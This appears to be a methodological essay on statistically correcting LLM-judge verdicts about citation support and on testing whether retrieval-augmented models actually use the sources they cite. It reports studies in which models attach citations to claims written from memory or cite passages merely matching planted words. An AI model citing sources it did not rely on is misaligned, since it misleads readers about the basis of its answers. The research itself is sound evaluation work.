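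Suppose a judge passes 60% of 10,000 claims. In a random sample of 200, it passes 59% and people find support for 49%. Prediction-powered inference gives a corrected rate of 60% + (49% − 59%) = 50%. The calculation does not require sensitivity or specificity, or division by J (sensitivity + specificity − 1). A later version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly, so with a very poor judge the estimate is close to the human rate in the sample.

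This method depends heavily on how people choose the sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes labelling only suspicious or borderline items as a realistic case. Judges probably make more mistakes on these items, so the average difference between judge and human labels in the sample would be a poor guide to the rest.

Lee and colleagues also found in simulations that prediction-powered inference was biased when the labelled claims had a different base rate from the claims to be graded. The Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both sets.

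### Balanced accuracy and its premise

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that researchers should choose judges by J instead of kappa, exact agreement or F1. They recommend reporting J as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges in the same order. They reason that people use judges mainly to compare systems, and J determines how much of a true difference between systems the judge preserves. Unlike the other measures, J also does not change with the base rate.

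In one of their examples, two judges look for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one. The counts also allow kappa to be calculated:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| Other responses wrongly flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Exact agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

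Collot and colleagues call judge A better, but judge B scores higher on kappa and exact agreement. Judge A preserves more of a true difference between systems, but it flags 20% of responses against judge B's 12%, so its flag rate varies more from sample to sample. Dividing J by the standard deviation of a single verdict gives 1.55 for judge A and 1.53 for judge B, so near this base rate the two would be about equally good at detecting a small difference with the same number of responses.

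The paper also reports a simulation of 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked systems best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for exact agreement and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew each judge's error rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half the candidates were worse than guessing. It did not include kappa, so the case against kappa rests on the algebra, which is sound if the human labels are correct.

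Collot and colleagues state this premise, writing that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known. However, human labels of citation support contain errors, and a few errors can greatly distort J when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose a perfect judge and an annotator both read 2,000 claims, 1,900 of them supported, and the annotator labels 95% of each kind correctly. The annotator rejects 95 of the 100 unsupported claims and, by mistake, 95 supported ones. The judge correctly passes those 95 supported claims, so it appears to wrongly pass half of the 190 claims the annotator rejected. Its measured specificity is 50% and its J is about 0.50.

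If half the claims had been supported, the same judge and annotator would have given a J of 0.90. J therefore also depends on the base rate when the human labels contain errors.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that sensitivity calculated from imperfect labels measures agreement with the annotator instead of correctness. Researchers can correct for this if they know the annotator's error rates and if the judge and the annotator make mistakes independently. Their mistakes are not independent when both tend to misread the same difficult quotes.

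### The 37.8% for claude-opus-5

In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, the judge rated 37.8% of the quoted claims from claude-opus-5 as fully supported. The 70 pairs with human labels offer a way to correct this figure. Because the researchers drew those pairs by verdict, the simplest method is to ask how often the first annotator would have chosen full support after each verdict, and apply those shares to the model's claims:

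| Judge's verdict | Claims from claude-opus-5 | Annotator chose full support | Estimated claims with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 244 | 30 of 30 | 244 |
| Partial | 399 | 4 of 30 | 53 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | 645 | | 297 (46%) |

The annotator upgraded only 4 of the 30 partial verdicts, but partial verdicts make up 62% of this model's claims, so the estimate rises by 8 points. With the second annotator's labels, the estimate would be 48%.

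An exact 95% interval for 4 out of 30 runs from 3.8% to 30.7%, which puts the share of fully supported claims between 40% and 57%. This range reflects only uncertainty about the upgrades, not possible errors among the judge's verdicts of full support or any mistakes by the annotator. All these values are compatible with the same table, whose kappa is 0.858.

The calculation also assumes that the annotator would upgrade partial verdicts equally often for every model. The sample is too small to check this for claude-opus-5. Its rate may differ because just over half of its claims have at least 35 words, compared with 29% of gpt-5.4's. Long claims contain more details for a judge to find missing or an annotator to overlook.

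The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes instead that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model. With the 70 pairs weighted to all 7,049 claims, sensitivity for full support is 3,902/4,306 = 90.6% and specificity is 100%, so the corrected rate is 37.8% / 0.906, or about 42%. The two estimates differ because claude-opus-5 has a much larger share of partial verdicts than the average model, and 70 pairs are too few to show which assumption is better.

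A second machine judge, Grok-4.3, rated only 29.6% of the same claims as fully supported. That result would have suggested a correction in the wrong direction, at least by the annotators' standard.

The comparison between models is much more reliable than the rate itself. Applying the same shares to gpt-5.4 raises its score from 76.9% to 79.9%, and its lead over claude-opus-5 shrinks from 39 points to 34. The two models would be level only if people upgraded about 68% of the partial verdicts on claude-opus-5 and 13% of those on gpt-5.4.

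### When correction makes the result worse

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so when J is low, a small mistake in an estimated error rate causes a large error in the corrected rate. Suppose half the claims are supported and researchers overestimate specificity by 5 percentage points. The corrected rate is then about 4 points too high if J is 0.6 and 10 points too high if J is 0.2.

Such mistakes are likely when researchers measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them, because a change of prompt may be enough to alter those rates. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" examples in the judge's prompt. Using mostly "yes" examples raised measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points without improving agreement with people, while an equal skew towards "no" left the judge close to the human consensus.

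Comparisons between systems are especially vulnerable if the judge's error rates differ between them. For example, suppose the true support rates are 60% for system A and 50% for system B. The judge passes 90% of supported claims from both, but it passes 30% of unsupported claims from A and 60% of those from B, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. The reported rates are then 66% for A and 75% for B. If researchers correct both using error rates measured only on A's claims, they get the right rate for A, 60%, but B's stays at 75%, so B's false lead grows from 9 points to 15.

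Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. Because the correct answers are known, Fiedler could compare each estimate with the truth. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on its answers and 0.38 on those from Qwen 2.5, and Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 and 0.53. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

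| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

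The uncorrected result already had the wrong sign, and correcting it with shared error rates made it two or three times as large, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left intervals too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimate had the correct sign but was much larger than the true lead.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference, with an interval, before sharing error rates between systems. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing them, but the correction can still be wrong when the difference is small. In mathematics, Gemma 3 was 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded the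 true difference.

Checking the judge separately on each of the 14 clinical models, with 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims per model, would require annotators to label 1,400 pairs instead of 70. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the margin of error on each model's J would still be about 0.15.

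## Support for a claim versus use of the source

Even a judge that never made a mistake about support would leave open whether the system used the sources it cites. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term *post-rationalization* for writing a sentence from memory and then attaching a document that happens to agree. They define a citation as faithful if it meets three conditions:

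1. The document is among those the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

A support judge tests the second condition. The third concerns use, and a citation can meet either one without the other. *ContextCite* (2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a fact in a document and writes something false. The document caused the statement but doesn't support it. Wallat and colleagues' example about the capital of Germany helps to fill in the other combinations:

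| | Source supports the claim | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **System used the source** | It reads that Berlin is the capital, repeats this and cites the document | It misreads a document and cites it |
| **System did not use the source** | It remembers that Berlin is the capital and cites a document that agrees | It remembers that Berlin is the capital and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife |

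*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* reports a "faithfulness" of 0.581 for one version of its agent. This is the share of cited claims that the paper's judge considered supported, so it concerns the columns of this table, not the rows.

### The argument from identical pairs

A support judge cannot detect post-rationalization because of what it reads. The argument has three premises:

1. The judge and the annotator see only the claim and the cited text, sometimes with the question.
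2. Whether the system relied on that text is a fact about how it produced the answer.
3. A system can produce the same claim with the same citation whether or not it relied on the text.

Suppose two systems both write that a patient with kidney disease should have a blood pressure below 130/80, and both cite the same line of the same guideline. The first system took the figure from the guideline, while the second produced it from its training and added the citation afterwards. The judge and the annotator receive identical text from both systems, so neither has a basis for treating them differently.

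If the same thing happens on 1,000 claims, the judge and the annotator can agree on every one, with a kappa of 1 for each system, even though the first system used all its sources and the second used none. A system that used 300 of them would give the same result. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) make the related point in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that the sources that corroborate an output stay the same if a different model writes it.

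Under Wallat and colleagues' definition, a faithful citation must also support its claim, so the share of citations that are faithful can't exceed the share that support their claims. The first annotator found full support in 34 of the 70 pairs in the clinical sample. If only full support counts, then by that annotator's labels between 0 and 34 of the citations (0% to 49%) are faithful. Labelling 7,000 pairs would make the upper limit more precise but leave the lower limit at 0.

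### What a single answer reveals about use

The third premise says only that both histories are possible. For some claims, one is much more likely.

A long verbatim quote is good evidence that the system copied from a document. In the clinical study, every quote claude-opus-5 gave appeared in the guidelines. A model would seldom reproduce so many passages exactly from memory, although it may have memorised parts of a well-known guideline. A quote is weaker evidence that the model based the accompanying claim on the document, since it could have decided on the claim first and then looked for a matching passage.

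The claim about low-dose aspirin gave a starting week that its quote lacked. The model may have taken the week from another part of the guideline section or from its training data. The label "partial support" is correct in either case, so it doesn't show where the week came from.

Facts that the model could not have learned in training are better evidence that the system used a source. If an answer correctly gives a patient's latest test result, or a figure from a report published after the model was trained, the system must have taken it from its input. But if several documents contain the same figure, the answer doesn't show which one the system used. And many of the questions people ask are about facts that a large model has already learned.

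### Whether use matters if the source supports the claim

When checking a single claim, a reader mostly needs to know whether the cited source supports it, not how the system came to write it. If a sound guideline gives a blood pressure target of 130/80, it is just as good a reason to believe that figure when the system produced the figure without using the guideline. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) therefore go too far when they argue, in *Cited but Unused*, that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce.

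A fact-checker needs to know only whether a source supports a claim, but other purposes require knowing whether the model used the source. Worledge and colleagues discuss several of these, mainly with training data in mind. Paying authors whose work contributed to an output requires knowing what caused the output, as does confirming that deleted data no longer influence a model. A lawyer who drafts a rental contract with a model may need to know both whether local law supports the draft and whether the model borrowed its terms from another state's contracts.

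The same distinction matters for documents that a system retrieves. A developer tracing a false statement wants the passage that the model misread, which a search for supporting text would not find. Two systems could also have the same support score before a hospital replaces an old guideline. After the update, a system that relies on its documents will change its answers, while one that relies on memory may keep giving the old ones.

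Whether a system used the sources it cites can also matter to ordinary readers when the evidence is mixed. A system that chooses an answer first and then searches for documents that support it may miss documents that contradict it, even though each citation supports its claim.

### Planting words in another document

Van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that input and output alone do not show whether a model used a document. This is true of a single answer to a familiar question, but researchers can learn more by changing the documents and asking again.

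Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, typically two to four words such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document, and ran the question again. They counted citations of the altered document as signs of post-rationalization, because merely containing the phrase is not a good reason for a document to be cited.

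| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for that phrase |
|---|---|
| Unrelated document | 12% |
| Document the model had rated relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of new answers in which the old phrase appeared again.

In the experiment by Wallat and colleagues, Command R+ cited 57% of the altered documents in one group. They summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the experiment did not measure the share of citations in normal use whose sources the model ignored. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may still have cited the original document too.

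In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage could gain a citation only by displacing another. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still available.

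Khan and Bhuyan also added a control. They asked how often the model would cite the same passage without the planted words, and subtracted that rate. The table gives their main results, for passages that the model had received but not cited:

| Question set | Source of passages | Planted passage cited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
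| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

They describe the rate on Wikipedia-based questions as roughly one in seven. That matches two of the three sets, but the rate across all three is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight.

### Why 57% became one in seven

Subtracting the control rate does not explain the lower figure, because that rate is zero in the main version of the test. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and the model always picks its most likely next word. It therefore repeats its original answer, which by design did not cite the passage.

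The control matters much more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions, all 69 such passages were cited somewhere in the answer without planting, because the researchers had chosen them for being cited. After planting, 58 of the 69 (84%) were still cited somewhere in the answer. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the figure was 9 of 69 (13%).

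Part of the gap comes from how the two studies count cases. Khan and Bhuyan include every case, while Wallat and colleagues leave out answers in which the phrase did not recur. If none of the omitted answers cited the altered document for the same statement, the 57% would fall to between 36% and 40% of all cases. The difference in counting therefore explains at most about half of the gap between 57% and 14%. The rest probably reflects the different models, the one-citation rule and the choice of planted words, but neither study varied these one at a time.

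Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for both results. They instruct the model to answer only from the numbered passages, and after planting, one more passage contains words from the answer. A model that cites that passage may be following the instruction clumsily. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

A careful support judge should reject many of these citations anyway. A plot summary that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't show who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The planting test is good evidence that models choose citations partly by matching words, but it doesn't measure how often a supporting source went unused.

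### Agents trained to find correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The training rewards correct final answers and, for R-Search, also steps in the search. None of the rewards depends on citing the right passage.

The agents followed the planted words about as often as the original model. Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from it by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points across the four question sets, and the interval for every difference included zero. R-Search followed the planted words more often than the original model on all four sets, and the difference was clear on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%).

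The study could reliably detect a change of about 7 points, so a large improvement is unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one. Every agent received the same five passages and could not search. This kept the comparison fair, but the agents might cite differently when they choose their own documents.

### Changing a fact in the documents

Abbas and colleagues test more directly whether a model's answer came from the passages it was given. They find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false value, and ask the question again. The model relied on the passages if it gives the false value and on memory if it repeats the original.

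In one test, altered passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037, the correct year, and cited two of those passages. In another test, it gave the altered date of 1967 for the first iPhone's release.

Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to between 89% and 100% of these claims, about as often as to claims from the passages.

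With Qwen2.5-7B, the share from memory rose with the size of the change, from 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years off to 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures a sensible rejection of absurd dates. The smallest change probably gives the best estimate for ordinary documents.

Small editing oversights also affect the rate. The researchers at first changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the right year. Fixing this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

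The experiment also helps to show how well a model's prior knowledge predicts whether it used its documents. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 claims, and 29 of these (13.2%) came from memory. Of the 205 claims for which it could not, only 6 (2.9%) did. Not knowing a fact is thus fairly strong evidence that the model used its documents. But the model also followed the altered passages on 191 of the 220 claims for which it knew the original value, so prior knowledge is weak evidence that it ignored them.

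Three annotators who could not see the automatic classifications judged 120 of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B. Their kappas with those classifications ranged from 0.54 to 0.64. The annotators' majority label differed from the automatic one on 20 answers. On 18 of these, the majority chose "memory" and the automatic label was "passages". In 15 of the 18, the answer contained the false value and an objection that it looked wrong. People can therefore label use in addition to support, but they need an altered document to label use, and the labels need their own validation.

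Abbas and colleagues also report that entailment models, which score support, could not distinguish remembered claims from claims based on the passages. On Qwen2.5-7B's cited claims, the checker gave a remembered claim a lower support score than a passage-based one only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The editing had removed the original value from every passage, so none of the 35 remembered claims cited a passage that contained its value, and a good support judge should have rejected them all. Their explanation, that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with it, therefore cannot explain this result. The result shows that these checkers fail to detect changed numbers. In normal use, the passage would contain the remembered value, and even a perfect judge would pass the claim.

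Van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run to the other to see what made it start a citation. A match between names in the question and the document had a strong effect. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the most decisive factors.

Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the process that triggers a citation may be separate from the one that produces the answer and run alongside it. If so, a citation could point to the source the model used even though the citation did not depend on that use. The evidence is tentative, since they studied one small model, mostly with a single document at a time, and did not trace how it produced the answer.

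### Reliable, current, applicable and representative sources

A support label also omits several properties of the source. Neither the claim nor the quote shows whether a newer edition of a guideline exists. A recommendation may support a claim word for word but apply to a different group of patients, which is why the study of Chinese legal reports graded applicability separately.

A label for a single claim-source pair cannot show whether a report's sources are representative, because that depends on the whole set. Suppose ten trials have tested a treatment and three found a benefit. A report that cites only those three can mislead its readers even if the sources fully support every sentence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) examines this problem in deep research agents, whose early findings influence what they search for next and when they stop. The paper estimates the direction of the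 evidence across all the available documents, using a record of how likely the agent was to select each one. Measured against the true average, this estimate had a lower mean absolute error than an average of the documents the agent had read. The error was 9.2% lower on questions from systematic reviews and 60.1% lower on records from a public research agent.

In their study of AI search systems, Seo and colleagues judged the type of source as well as whether it supported the claim. They scored each combination of topic and publisher type from 1 to 5 and counted a score of 1 or 2 as unsuitable. On a medical topic, for example, a personal blog scores 1 and a government agency scores 5. This is a rough measure of reliability because it ignores the quality of the individual page.

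By these rules, 19.8% of the citations passed the check on support and failed only because the type of source was unsuitable. The two checks can also rank systems in opposite orders. GPT-5 failed on support in 42.3% of its citations and on suitability in 8.0%, while Claude Haiku failed on support in 12.3% and on suitability in 30.1%.

The same model made all the judgements, but Seo and colleagues did not assume that good agreement on support would carry over to the rest. They validated five kinds of label separately, each on 200 samples with three annotators:

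| What the judge labelled | Agreement with the majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wanted to know | 89.0% | 0.862 |
| Purpose of the source | 88.5% | 0.862 |
| Subject of the source | 83.5% | 0.817 |
| Type of publisher | 83.0% | 0.796 |
| Support | 90.5% | 0.858 |

The paper's main text gives a slightly different range of kappas, 0.788 to 0.879.

Five separate checks do not validate the judge's verdict on suitability, which depends on two of the labels, subject and publisher. If the judge's errors on these labels were independent, it would get both right for about 69% of sources (0.835 × 0.830). Agreement on suitability is probably higher, because some errors would not change the verdict. For example, a personal blog is unsuitable whether the subject is medicine or law. Measuring that agreement would require comparing the judge's suitability verdicts with people's.
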